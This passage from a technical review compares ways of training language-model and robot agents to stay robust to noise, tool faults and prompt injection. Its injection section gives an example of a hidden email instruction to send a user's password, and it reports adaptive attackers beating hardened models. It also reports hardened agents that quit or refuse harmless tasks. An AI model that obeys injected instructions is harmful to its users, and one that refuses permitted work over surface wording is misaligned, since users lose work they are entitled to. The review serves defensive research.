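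Across all six areas, the 8B NoisyAgent would have completed 688 of 2,312 clean attempts and the clean-trained agent 660. For the 32B model, the totals would be 865 and 827. If all the attempts were independent, the standard error of each difference would be just over 30, so leads of 28 and 38 could both be due to chance. This estimate is rough because the two agents faced the same tasks and attempts at one task tend to succeed or fail together. The twelve gains also come from only two pairs of trained agents, and the paper describes repeated evaluations but no repeated training runs. The results are therefore at best weak evidence that training with noise improves clean performance. They are better evidence that it did no visible harm, even though NoisyAgent had fewer clean attempts to learn from.

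The gains under noise are more convincing. By the same count, NoisyAgent completed 85 more noisy attempts than the clean-trained agent when both used the 8B model, and 104 more when both used the 32B model. Each difference is about three standard errors. But the test noise was similar to the training noise, so these scores measure how well the agents handle familiar kinds of noise. Chen and Cai also helped develop AgentNoiseBench.

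### What noise does to agents that never trained with it

The effect of noise varied widely among models trained without it. In retail, noise lowered the original 32B model's score from 49.1 to 31.1 per cent and the clean-trained 32B model's from 58.6 to 37.7 per cent. In telecoms, the clean-trained 32B model lost less than 5 points.

Clean training still improved performance in noise. In the noisy tests, the 8B model completed about 336 attempts before training, 502 after clean training and 587 after NoisyAgent's training. Clean training alone therefore produced two-thirds of the improvement for the 8B model, and it produced 57 per cent for the 32B model. An agent that has learned to look up orders correctly will probably also do so more often when the customer is vague.

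### When every attempt is noisy

Chen and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time, using the 8B model on delivery tasks. This is the most useful comparison in the paper because it includes agents trained only in noise.

| Training | Clean test | Noisy test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.75 | 11.75 |
| Clean attempts only | 21.25 | 16.00 |
| Noise in every attempt | 14.75 | 13.25 |
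| Noise in at most half, fixed difficulty | 21.50 | 20.00 |
| Noise in at most half, rising difficulty | 22.25 | 21.50 |

The agent trained with noise in every attempt scored 6.5 points lower in the clean test than the clean-trained agent. It scored only one point higher than the model before training, so the noise removed nearly all the benefit of training. It also scored 2.75 points lower than the clean-trained agent in the noisy test. Bono and colleagues found the same pattern in PacMan, but the 2.75-point difference here is only about 11 attempts in 400 and could easily be due to chance.

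The loss disappeared when at most half the training attempts had noise. The agent matched one trained without noise on the clean test and scored 4 to 5.5 points higher on the noisy one. Most of this benefit remained when the noise stayed at one difficulty, so the clean attempts seem to matter more than the gradual increase in difficulty.

One likely reason is that noise made success too rare. The trainer discards any group of attempts that all earn the same reward. If the agent completes a hard task 5 per cent of the time, there is a 19 per cent chance that all 32 attempts in a group fail. If noise lowers the success rate to 1 per cent, that chance rises to 72 per cent. When half the attempts are clean, the agent can still succeed in some of those and learn from them how to do the task.

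But the comparison removes the full method's clean warm-up as well as the clean attempts. The difficulty rule also needs clean attempts to calculate the gap, and the paper does not explain how the noise level was set without them. Every agent trained for 100 updates, and the agent in constant noise may have needed more. Chen and colleagues report that the clean-trained agent was also still improving late in training, so NoisyAgent's one-point lead in the clean test might not last.

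### Fewer tool calls and longer replies

In the noisy retail test, the 8B NoisyAgent made 11.4 tool calls per conversation and the clean-trained agent made 13.7. In the clean test, they made 6.7 and 7.4. NoisyAgent apparently learned to waste fewer calls when results were unreliable.

It also wrote about twice as much in clean conversations, producing 3,923 tokens (words or parts of words) against 1,982 for the clean-trained agent. The success score does not account for length, but longer replies take users more time to read and cost more to generate, so an agent can be worse to use even if it completes no fewer tasks in clean conditions.

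Chen and colleagues describe a noisy conversation in which a customer wants to return a keyboard and a mouse. The original model found both orders and got the customer's confirmation, but then recommended desk lamps and never recorded the return. NoisyAgent recorded both returns at once. In 78 per cent of 23 retail tasks where only NoisyAgent succeeded, the original model similarly gathered the information but failed to act on it. The original model had no task training, so clean training might have corrected the same fault.

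### Training on edited requests and tool lists

Constant noise did no such damage in *AgentRobustBench*, which trained a smaller model on easier tasks. Its benchmark has 3,721 test items, built from 199 clean requests and 22 types of perturbation. Each item requires a single step, usually one tool call, and fixed rules compare the agent's call with the correct one.

Four types of perturbation change the wording, for instance by adding typos to the request or rephrasing a tool's description. Six add distracting tools, some of which have the same name as the correct one. Another six change names and labels that advertise a tool's cost or speed. In the benchmark, these are called reward perturbations because they alter the information an agent uses to judge which tool is better, but they do not change the training reward. The last six are runtime errors, such as a timeout or a message that the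 agent has sent too many requests. The test program returns the error after the agent's first call and scores what the agent does next.

Across 21 models, rewording lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, while runtime errors lowered it by about 30 and misleading labels by about 40. Larger models were not reliably more robust. For example, runtime errors lowered accuracy by 38 points for Qwen3-32B and 29 points for Qwen3-8B.

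The lowest scores may partly reflect a debatable answer key. In one item, the user asks for the capital of Brazil, and the expected answer is a call to a newly added tool with an abbreviated name. An agent scores zero if it calls the original tool, even though that tool is still available and its name contains the word "capital".

The training recipe, ToolRL-DR, applies domain randomisation to tool use by sampling edited examples, much as a robot simulator samples masses and friction. Its developers used GRPO to train two versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters. They trained one on 3,905 perturbed examples and the other on a mix of 2,006 clean and 1,994 perturbed examples. Neither version's training included runtime errors, because the examples were written in advance and could not respond to the agent's calls. For comparison, the developers used ToolRL, a public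 model that another team had trained from the same starting point on clean examples.

| Test | Before training | Clean examples only | Perturbed examples only | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 60.8% | 63.8% | 64.3% | 65.8% |
| Rewording | 59.4% | 61.8% | 63.4% | 60.9% |
| Distracting tools | 41.3% | 49.5% | 49.6% | 50.6% |
| Misleading labels | 16.2% | 18.8% | 31.2% | 29.5% |
| Runtime errors | 37.1% | 32.3% | 41.2% | 42.6% |

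In the clean test, the agent trained only on perturbed examples got 128 of 199 tasks right, and the clean-trained agent got 127. Each score has a 95 per cent interval of ±6.5 percentage points, so the test is too small to detect a drop of a few points in clean performance. The intervals also cover only the uncertainty from the choice of test items. Each condition had one training run, and the clean-trained agent came from a different team, so some of the differences could come from the training runs rather than the perturbations.

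The perturbed training examples contained both misleading labels and distracting tools. Training on them clearly helped agents handle misleading labels but made almost no difference with distracting tools. Exposure to a perturbation is evidently not always enough for an agent to learn how to handle it.

### Runtime errors that were absent from training

The improvement on runtime errors is more surprising. These errors lowered the clean-trained agent's score by 31.5 points and lowered the score of the agent trained on perturbed examples by 23.1 points, a drop about 27 per cent smaller.

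Before any training, however, the model lost only 23.7 points. Clean training raised its clean accuracy but lowered its accuracy on runtime errors from 37.1 to 32.3 per cent. The perturbed-trained agent led the clean-trained one by 8.9 points, of which 4.8 correspond to harm from clean training and 4.1 to improvement on the original model. After clean training, accuracy on runtime errors also fell in the benchmark's two other ToolRL models, from 36.8 to 32.5 per cent in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 34.3 to 33.2 per cent in one based on Llama.

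Clean training by imitation was much worse. A model trained to copy correct calls from clean examples scored 59.8 per cent in the clean test but only 2 per cent after runtime errors. Its examples never included a failed call, so it had no demonstration of what to do after one. Laskey and colleagues designed DART to fill this gap for robots.

*AgentRobustBench* attributes the transfer to persistence. The clean-trained agent failed 808 of the 1,194 runtime-error tests, and in 380 of them it gave up, making no further call and often telling the user to try again later. The agent trained on perturbed examples failed 702 and gave up in about 240. It made slightly more wrong calls, 462 instead of 428, but this increase was much smaller than the drop in giving up.

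Retrying works well in this test because the error always goes away. In another test, the timeout recurred on later tries, up to three times in all, and the clean-trained agent's accuracy fell from 47.7 to 14.6 per cent. The first test also gives full credit for repeating a call after a message that the user's credentials are invalid or expired. In real use, it would often be better to ask the user for new credentials.

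A separate experiment tested whether training on other perturbations improves accuracy on misleading labels. The researchers trained one agent on rewording and distracting tools alone, and another on the same number of examples that also included misleading labels. Accuracy on misleading labels was 18.8 per cent for the clean-trained agent, 23.0 per cent for the first agent and 30.3 per cent for the second. The first agent's 4.2-point gain over the clean-trained agent (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 6.8) was a little over a third of the second agent's gain.

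### Why constant noise hurt one agent and not the other

Both NoisyAgent and ToolRL-DR included a version trained without clean examples, but only NoisyAgent's failed. One reason is task length. ToolRL-DR edits what the agent reads before a single step, so a mistake cannot affect later steps, whereas NoisyAgent's faults occur throughout a conversation. Clean retail conversations involved about seven calls. If each call had a 10 per cent chance of a fault that the agent could not get past, a task of that length would succeed 48 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for a one-call task.

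The tasks also differ in whether the agent can still solve them. ToolRL-DR's examples always include the correct tool, and the trainer knows the right call in advance. An attempt can earn part of the reward for correct formatting, or for choosing the right tool but getting a detail wrong, so failed attempts can earn different rewards and the agent can learn from them. NoisyAgent keeps the user's goal unchanged, but a tool that returns false information may leave the agent unable to find out the truth. If the reward is for completing the whole conversation, a sensible attempt then counts as a failure.

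ToolRL-DR's noise was milder as well. A quarter of its perturbation types only reworded the text, which hardly affected accuracy, so many of the "perturbed" training examples were nearly clean. If the benchmark's results are a guide, the untrained 3B model could solve about 36 per cent of a mixture like the one it trained on, while the untrained 8B model completed under 12 per cent of noisy delivery attempts. Successes were therefore much more common at the start of ToolRL-DR's training.

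Finally, clean training raised the 3B model's clean score by only 3 points, or six of 199 tasks, compared with 7.5 points for the 8B model on delivery. Perturbed training could have eliminated that entire gain, and a test this small would hardly have shown it.

The studies also used different models and different kinds of task, so they can't show which of these reasons matters most. An experimenter could separate two of them by training one agent on one-step tasks and another on long tasks, with runtime errors in every attempt. If only the agent trained on long tasks failed to learn, accumulated faults would be the better explanation. For now, mixing in clean attempts is the safer choice for developers, because neither study found a clear advantage in leaving them out.

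### Irrelevant detail and unfamiliar tasks

An agent may also face tasks quite unlike those it was trained on. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B in one of four text-based environments and tested it in the other three, with three random seeds. The environments were WebShop, where the agent looks for products in an online shop; Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box across a grid; ALFWorld, which consists of household chores; and SciWorld, where the agent carries out laboratory experiments.

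In preliminary experiments, reinforcement learning raised scores in the training environment but lowered them elsewhere, by an amount that depended on the training environment. Training on Sokoban prepared agents better for SciWorld than training on ALFWorld did, although ALFWorld's household chores resemble SciWorld's laboratory work much more than Sokoban's box puzzles do. Liu and colleagues found that agents transferred better when their training environment gave them more information to process and required more planning. With only four environments, many other properties could explain the same ranking.

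They therefore changed one property directly, adding small amounts of irrelevant content to the descriptions the agent read during training without changing the task. They report that this consistently improved performance in the other environments. This is stronger evidence than the ranking because it compares the same environment with and without the added content. A plausible explanation is that the agent has to learn to pick out what matters, which also helps it in other tasks.

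The result is about transfer to unfamiliar tasks, so it doesn't show whether adding irrelevant detail during training lowers clean performance in the environment where the agent trained. If ordinary training makes an agent worse at unfamiliar tasks, the added detail can help by reducing that loss, even if the agent ends up no better than it was before training.

Some of the test environments were also not entirely new to the model. The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so its scores there could hardly fall. Liu and colleagues therefore first gave it 20 training updates on WebShop, which raised its success rate there to 34.4 per cent. For SciWorld they had to use expert demonstrations, combined with the model's own attempts at WebShop and ALFWorld. Skills from this preparation stayed stable during later training in other environments, but performance dropped in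 environments that the preparation had left out. Earlier training can therefore matter as much as the perturbation an agent trains with.

### Perturbed demonstrations

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept the tasks similar but changed the tools. They trained two agents from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 6,050 examples of map queries and calculations, one by imitation and the other with GRPO. Both scored nearly perfectly when the test conditions matched the training. Perturbed training could hardly improve those scores, so the useful comparison is how much each agent's score fell when conditions changed.

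The 880 test examples included changes that did not appear in the training examples. Some replaced a tool's name with a random code, so the agent had to read the description to know what the tool did. Others kept a familiar name but changed the description to forbid using the tool. A tool that had multiplied by 0.5 might now multiply by 0.1, or return nothing and give no error message.

Both agents did worse, in different ways. The imitation-trained agent relied on memorised names and call sequences. The reinforcement-learning agent interpreted the descriptions better but was poor at recognising when a task had become impossible. Lv and colleagues blame its reward, which encouraged finishing tasks and offered little reward for stopping.

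To make the imitation-trained agent more robust, Lv and colleagues use perturbation-augmented fine-tuning, which adds abnormal tool results and altered names to the demonstrations. The agent can't rely on memorised names when they keep changing, and it sees what to do when a result is missing. Lv and colleagues report that this reduced the performance losses under changed conditions. They kept the exact test variations out of the training data, but renaming tools in the test is the same general kind of change as altering names in training.

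Their scoring also reveals a conflict with ToolRL-DR's lesson about persistence. They measure how quickly an agent abandons a broken tool with the score

e^−(n − 1),

where n is the number of times the agent repeats an invalid call. One such call gives a score of 1, two give 0.37 and three give 0.14. In *AgentRobustBench*, repeating the correct call after an error earns full marks. Each rule makes sense for its own kind of fault, since a timeout may pass but a withdrawn tool will not come back. An agent that has practised only with temporary faults may learn to keep calling a tool that no longer exists.

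## Language-model agents trained against prompt injection

Tool faults occur at random, but an outsider can also write text to mislead an agent. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in data that the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a tool's result. For example, a user might ask for a summary of an inbox in which one message contains an instruction to send the user's password to a stranger. An agent that sends the password has mistaken part of the data for a request.

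Prompt injection is an adversarial perturbation of what the agent observes. The agent can't just discard the data containing the injection, because the user's task may depend on that data. It could defeat every attack by refusing every task, so a low rate of successful attacks means little without the agent's score on ordinary tasks.

### How developers harden an agent

Hardening is further training on tasks whose data contain injections. In imitation training, developers record the agent's actions on a clean task, add an injection to the task's data, and train the agent to take the same actions. In preference training, they pair a response that answers the user with one that follows the injection, and train the agent so that the first becomes more likely relative to the second.

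In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts the attacked task itself. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, use the reward

r = u(1 − v),

where u is 1 if the agent completes the user's task and v is 1 if it carries out the injected one. Both are otherwise 0, so the agent earns 1 only by doing its job and ignoring the injection. On clean tasks the reward is u. In PIPETTE, the hardening method that this team from Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH developed, a quarter of the training tasks are clean.

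### Ordinary tasks before and after hardening

He et al. used one set of simulated tasks to train four models against prompt injection, then tested them on another set, AgentDojo, which has 97 clean tasks in office work, messaging, travel and banking. Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, completed 61.86 per cent of the clean tasks before this training and 64.95 per cent afterwards.

That is 60 tasks against 63, with one attempt at each. Even if the two versions differed on only three tasks, all three would favor the same version by chance one time in four, and the evidence would be weaker still if they differed on more. Of the other three models, one gained a task and two lost one each. PIPETTE did not visibly harm clean performance, but the gain on Qwen3-4B is no evidence of an improvement.

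Results for other methods vary much more. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) revises SecAlign, an earlier preference-training method. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian et al., 2026) trains a model to respond to data containing an injection as the original model would respond to the same data without it. The table gives the percentage of AgentDojo's clean tasks that each model completed.

| Hardening method | Model | Before | After | Tested by |
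|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIPETTE | Qwen3-4B | 61.9 | 64.9 | He and colleagues |
| PIPETTE | Qwen3.6-27B | 93.8 | 92.8 | He and colleagues |
| SecOPD | Qwen3.6-27B | 93.8 | 84.5 | He and colleagues |
| Meta-SecAlign | Llama-3.1-8B | 40.2 | 29.9 | He and colleagues |
| Meta-SecAlign | Qwen3-4B | 43.3 | 42.3 | Chen and colleagues |
| Meta-SecAlign | Qwen3.6-27B | 89.7 | 87.6 | Chen and colleagues |
| Meta-SecAlign | Llama-3.3-70B | 59.8 | 84.5 | Chen and colleagues |
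| SecAlign | Llama-3.3-70B | 59.8 | 6.2 | Chen and colleagues |

Chen and colleagues describe the 25-point gain on Llama-3.3-70B as specific to that model, so it may not show that hardening improves clean performance in general. The original model often produced no usable tool call or repeated the same calls in a loop. Hardening removed both faults, but they could not establish why. The two Qwen models completed only one or two fewer tasks with Meta-SecAlign.

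He and colleagues got less favourable results when they retested rival methods. Meta-SecAlign reduced the number of tasks Llama-3.1-8B completed from 39 to 29, and SecOPD reduced Qwen3.6-27B's from 91 to 82. Peng and colleagues had reported that SecOPD kept clean performance within a few percentage points, but the clean tests they list cover instruction following, science and mathematics, not tool use, so they could miss a decline in the model's performance as an agent.

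Scores from different teams are not comparable. The same unhardened Qwen3-4B completed 60 tasks in He and colleagues' tests and 42 in Chen and colleagues', a bigger difference than most hardening effects.

None of these comparisons includes an agent that received the same amount of extra training without attacks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) include one in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*. Using a version of the adversarial loop used for simulated robots, they trained Gemma 3 12B on web-browsing tasks against a second language model that learned to write injections. They trained another agent only to complete the tasks. The table gives the percentage of new tasks each agent completed, averaged over three seeds for the trained agents.

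| Agent | No attack | Strongest attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 38 | 15 |
| Trained on tasks only | 59 | 26 |
| Trained against attacks | 56 | 35 |

The hardened agent beats the original model by 18 points in the clean test but scores 3 points below the agent trained on tasks alone. Wang and colleagues call these last two scores comparable, but with standard errors of about one point, the hardened agent is probably slightly worse on clean tasks. Under attack it scores 9 points above the task-only agent, so it has the higher average score if more than 3/(3 + 9), or a quarter, of the deployment involves attacks this strong.

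The hardened agent faced an injection at every step of its reinforcement learning and still learned the tasks, unlike the NoisyAgent version trained with noise in every attempt. One likely reason is that many injections were easy to ignore. The untrained attacker misled the original agent in only 2 per cent of episodes, and early attackers stayed in the pool of opponents throughout training. Wang and colleagues had also given the agent successful demonstrations before reinforcement learning, so it rarely had to discover a solution under attack.

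### Agents that learn to quit

In He and colleagues' experiments, standard hardening reduced performance on clean tasks more than their own method did. They trained two models by imitation and by reinforcement learning on each of three collections of attacks, and all twelve agents completed fewer clean tasks than the original models. Llama-3.1-8B went from completing 39 tasks to as few as 15 after imitation and as few as 25 after reinforcement learning.

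He et al.'s explanation is that an agent can learn to quit whenever its data look suspicious. Quitting stops both the attack and the user's task. An agent that judges this by wording will also quit clean tasks, for example when a harmless document contains a sentence phrased as a command.

Neither standard training method corrects this habit well. Imitation learning gives the agent no feedback once it departs from the recorded demonstrations. Reinforcement learning gives feedback, but only as a single score for the whole attempt. An agent that quits scores zero, the same as one that obeys the injection, even though it may have been right to distrust the injected instruction and wrong only to abandon the task.

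Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, found that some hardened agents refuse before they have read any outside data. Llama-3-8B trained with SecAlign refused to act at the first step on 47 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 1 per cent for the original model. Li and Zhao also gave agents 61 harmless technical passages containing phrases such as "override timeout settings". The SecAlign version refused about a quarter of them, while the original model refused none.

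Li and Zhao also report large falls in task completion, from 86.6 to 63.9 per cent on Llama-3-8B and from 50.5 to 1.0 per cent on Mistral-7B. These scores are not strictly clean, because they added attack-like phrases to about 30 per cent of the tool results. The completion and time-out rates add up to 100 per cent for every agent, so "completion" may include wrong answers that arrived in time. The refusals at the first step are better evidence, because the agents had not yet seen any tool results.

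*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) traces such refusals to features that happen to be common in the training attacks. Inserting a single word or symbol typical of attacks raised false refusals by up to 50 per cent. Moving a harmless task towards the end of the prompt raised its rejection rate from below 10 per cent to as much as 90 per cent.

The position of injections in training also explains much of SecAlign's collapse on Llama-3.3-70B. SecAlign's training always placed the injection at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, the user's request comes last, after the developer's general instructions, and the model often gave an empty response to it.

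Chen and colleagues therefore moved about half the injections to the beginning of the data. They also replaced training responses written by an older model with responses from the model they were hardening. With only one of these changes, the model completed 15.5 per cent of clean tasks. With both, it completed 84.5 per cent, and AgentDojo's attacks still succeeded less than 2 per cent of the time. Most of SecAlign's loss of performance on clean tasks therefore came from incidental features of the training data, not from resistance to attack itself.

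### Checking each action against the request

PIPETTE addresses quitting by giving the agent something more specific to do when data look suspicious. Before each tool call, the agent first writes out whether the latest tool result contains any instructions, then whether each planned call serves a goal the user authorised. The agent may use data to fill in the details of that goal, but not to add a new one. For example, if the user asks it to adjust a rent payment to match a landlord's notice, it can take the amount from the notice but cannot follow an instruction in it to pay somebody else.

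A separate model judges whether the agent carried out the checks properly, and good checks earn extra reward. PIPETTE also scores individual tokens. It compares the probability of each token under two added instructions, one to ignore the injection and one to obey it:

score = ln(P_ignore / P_obey).

A token with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 scores 1.1, and one with those probabilities swapped scores −1.1. The agent can therefore learn to keep the useful part of a response and drop the part that follows the injected instructions.

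He and colleagues added these parts one at a time on Qwen3-4B and measured the scores under attack on 420 tasks, using one kind of unseen attack.

| Training | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack | Clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 31.9% | 60 of 97 |
| Reward for the whole attempt | 3.6% | 45.5% | 58 of 97 |
| With the two checks | 2.4% | 56.9% | 59 of 97 |
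| With checks and token scores | 1.4% | 58.1% | 63 of 97 |

With the checks, the agent completed 48 more tasks under attack and attacks succeeded slightly less often, as one would expect if the agent stopped quitting. Neither the checks nor the token scores had an effect on clean tasks large enough to distinguish from chance. Across AgentDojo's four areas, the checks changed the tokens used per clean task by between −28 and +16 per cent, whereas NoisyAgent's training roughly doubled the length of clean conversations.

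### Variety and number of training attacks

Developers often use automated tools to find attacks that work and then train the agent on all of them. He et al. compared the attacks collected by two such tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69 per cent of the practice tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33 per cent and collected 4,282.

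They then tested the hardened agents on 40 tasks with three unseen kinds of attack. For each agent, the table gives the number of tasks on which the most successful kind of attack worked.

| Model and training | RL-Hammer's collection | PISmith's larger collection | PIPETTE's collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
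| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups, but two of those differences were only one or two tasks. Even if the collections were equally good, one of them would quite often lose at least three of the four comparisons. The gap of 19 to 11 is larger, at nearly two standard errors, but it comes from a single pair of training runs. The 40 tasks were also unusually vulnerable, because He and colleagues chose tasks where simple attacks had already succeeded against unhardened Qwen3-4B. The results show that a larger collection does not reliably give a better defence, but they are only weak evidence that it gives a worse one.

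He and colleagues suspect that both tools kept rewording a few successful tricks, such as falsely claiming that the user's task was finished. Training on thousands of rewordings may protect the agent only against those tricks. PIPETTE therefore gives its attack tool extra reward for successful attacks that use methods unlike those already in its collection. Agents trained on the resulting attacks did best in all four set-ups.

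This supports the idea that variety helps, but the number of attacks could also explain the result, because PIPETTE's collection was the largest for both models, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B and 2,112 on Llama-3.1-8B. A fairer test would draw the same number of attacks from each collection. A model also rated the variety of the attacks, and nobody has compared its ratings with human judgements.

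The strength of the training attacks also matters. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) repeatedly attacked the model during training and used the strongest injections they found. This lowered the success rates of three kinds of attack that adapt to the agent by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5 compared with Meta-SecAlign. When this was combined with a new training objective, the model showed no noticeable loss on nine clean benchmarks.

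### Attacks absent from training

Training against prompt injection often carries over to new tasks when the attacker uses fixed wording. Chen and colleagues trained Meta-SecAlign on ordinary questions and answers with simple injections and no tool calls, yet the training lowered the success rate of AgentDojo's attacks on Llama-3.3-70B from 14.7 to 1.9 per cent. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma agents on web browsing and tested them on AgentDojo, which has different tasks and attacks. Adversarial training lowered the attacks' success rate from 6.3 to 5.4 per cent, while training on tasks alone raised it to 8.0. Clean training made the agent somewhat more fragile under a shift it had not practised, as it did with runtime errors in *AgentRobustBench*.

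Protection is much less reliable when an attacker can study the agent's responses and revise the injection. In Peng and colleagues' tests on Qwen3.6-27B, Meta-SecAlign cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 99.4 to 28.9 per cent, but an attacker trained against the hardened model still succeeded 94.0 per cent of the time. With SecOPD, that rate was 9.0 per cent. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded at similar rates against the two methods, 5.5 and 4.7 per cent, so a fixed test can miss a large difference in protection.

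PIPETTE also made agents more resistant to adaptive attackers, which could make about 250 attempts on each of the 40 vulnerable tasks. The more successful of the two search methods succeeded on 28 tasks against unhardened Qwen3.6-27B, 12 after SecOPD and 2 after PIPETTE. On GPT-OSS-20B, PIPETTE reduced the number from 37 to 4. The attackers used a small 4-billion-parameter model, and He and colleagues expect that attackers with a larger budget might find more weaknesses. The attacks and specific tasks in the test were new to the agents, but the test shared some tools with training and had similar attack goals, such as transferring money to an attacker's account.

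## Tests on shifts left out of training

PIPETTE's tests used attacks similar to those in training, so they don't show whether perturbed training protects an agent in unforeseen conditions. Researchers can test this with a held-out shift, one that neither the perturbed-trained agent nor the clean-trained agent encountered in training.

The experimenter also needs both agents' clean scores. Suppose the perturbed-trained agent scores 110 in the clean environment and 70 on a slippery floor, while the clean-trained agent scores 100 and 60. The perturbed-trained agent is ahead by 10 on the slippery floor, but it was already ahead by 10 without it, and the floor lowers both scores by 40. Perturbed training has produced a better agent here, but not one that copes better with the change. The protection is

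(P_shift − C_shift) − (P_clean − C_clean),

where P is the perturbed-trained agent's score and C is the clean-trained agent's. In this example it is zero.

Results also depend on how far the test departs from training. If a robot has trained on floors with friction between 0.5 and 1.1, a test at 0.7 is interpolation because it falls inside that range. A test at 1.3 is extrapolation because the perturbation is of the same kind but stronger. A motor delay is a new kind of perturbation. Success at interpolation is no evidence that the robot will handle unforeseen conditions.

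### Default, random and extreme settings

Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built an early test of this sort from six simulated control tasks, each with three versions. The default version fixed physical parameters such as mass and friction. The random version drew them from a range around the default before every episode. The extreme version drew every parameter from just outside that range. HalfCheetah's motor power, for instance, was 0.9 in the default version, 0.7 to 1.1 in the random version, and either 0.5 to 0.7 or 1.1 to 1.3 in the extreme version.

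They compared two ordinary learning algorithms, A2C and PPO, with two methods designed for generalisation. EPOpt samples many environments but, after a warm-up, learns only from the 10 per cent of episodes with the lowest reward. RL² gives the agent a memory that lasts for two episodes in the same environment, so that it can work out the physics in the first and use it in the second. Each agent trained for 15,000 episodes. The table gives success rates averaged over the six tasks and five runs.

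| Method | Default in training and test | Random in training and test | Extrapolation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.1% | 76.6% | 63.7% |
| PPO | 78.2% | 70.6% | 48.4% |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2.5% | 7.7% | 2.4% |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85.4% | 85.2% | 59.3% |
| RL² with A2C | 45.8% | 46.3% | 33.5% |
| RL² with PPO | 22.2% | 29.9% | 21.4% |

Packer and colleagues concluded that ordinary algorithms generally did better than the specialised methods. Three of the four specialised combinations often failed to learn the default task, so their low scores elsewhere are weak evidence about generalisation. EPOpt with PPO beat ordinary PPO, but most of its lead in extrapolation came from Pendulum, a task where ordinary PPO never succeeded in the default version. Without Pendulum, EPOpt with PPO would score 60.2 in extrapolation and ordinary PPO 58.0.

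The extrapolation score is the geometric mean of three success rates: those of default-trained agents in the random and extreme versions, and that of random-trained agents in the extreme version. Because it averages both kinds of agent together, it cannot show whether randomised training helped. Suppose default-trained agents succeed 60 per cent of the time in the random version and 30 per cent in the extreme one, while random-trained agents succeed 50 per cent of the time in the extreme one. The score is the cube root of 60 × 30 × 50, or 44.8. It would still be 44.8 if the two extreme results were swapped, which would mean that randomised training did harm.

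Packer and colleagues also put default-trained agents at a disadvantage by choosing the ranges by hand so that these agents would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one. But the extreme settings were not always harder. In MountainCar, where the agent pushes a car up a hill, A2C succeeded 84 per cent of the time in the random version and had an extrapolation score of 90. Many of the extreme settings gave the agent a much stronger push, which made the hill easy to climb.

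Packer and colleagues observed that agents trained in the random version of an environment sometimes did better in the clean, default version than agents trained in the default version. They suggest that the variation stabilised training enough for the algorithm to find a better policy. They do not say how often the randomly trained agents did better, or by how much.

### One adversary or several

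An agent can fail under a perturbation of the same kind and strength as those it trained on if the pattern is different. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, give the example of a robot walking east while an adversary controls the wind. If the wind always blows from the north during training, the robot learns to lean north. It may then fall when the wind comes from the south or when there is no wind.

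One study tested whether agents could handle unfamiliar adversaries by training several agents, each against its own adversary, and then swapping the adversaries. The agents did well against the adversaries they had trained with and very poorly against the others, even though every adversary's disturbances had the same limit, a quarter of the agent's maximum command. Agents trained against three adversaries, with one drawn at random for each episode, coped with adversaries from other training runs.

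Vinitsky and colleagues then tried a new kind of shift, changes to the robot's mass and friction. They trained ten agents per condition with PPO and tested them in two ways. In the "range" tests, they varied the torso's mass and the whole body's friction. In the "uneven" tests, they gave some parts of the body the highest friction in the range and the rest the lowest. The table gives average rewards.

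| Test | Clean training | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, range | 1,182 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 | 2,662 |
| Hopper, uneven | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| HalfCheetah, range | 5,659 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 | 3,864 |
| HalfCheetah, uneven | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant, range | 6,336 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 | 6,743 |
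| Ant, uneven | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Training against a single adversary made little difference in most of these tests. Training against three or five was better than clean training in every test, even though the agents had never trained with altered mass or friction. The gain was large on Hopper and moderate on HalfCheetah. On Ant, training against several adversaries was hardly better than training against one.

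Domain randomisation had an advantage in the range tests because its agents had trained on the exact masses and frictions tested. It was the best method on Hopper and Ant but the worst on HalfCheetah, where its agents did well at very low friction and badly elsewhere. When Vinitsky and colleagues changed the friction range from 0.1–0.9 times the normal value to 0.5–1.5 times, domain randomisation became the most robust method on HalfCheetah too. Randomising the right parameter over a poor range can therefore still reduce performance.

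The range tests were not entirely unseen for the other agents either, because Vinitsky and colleagues used them to choose the training settings. They kept the uneven tests for the final evaluation, so those results are better evidence. But the table contains no clean scores, and on HalfCheetah and Ant even the range tests never included normal friction. Some of the gains may therefore come from generally better policies rather than protection against the shift.

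### Natural changes to the picture

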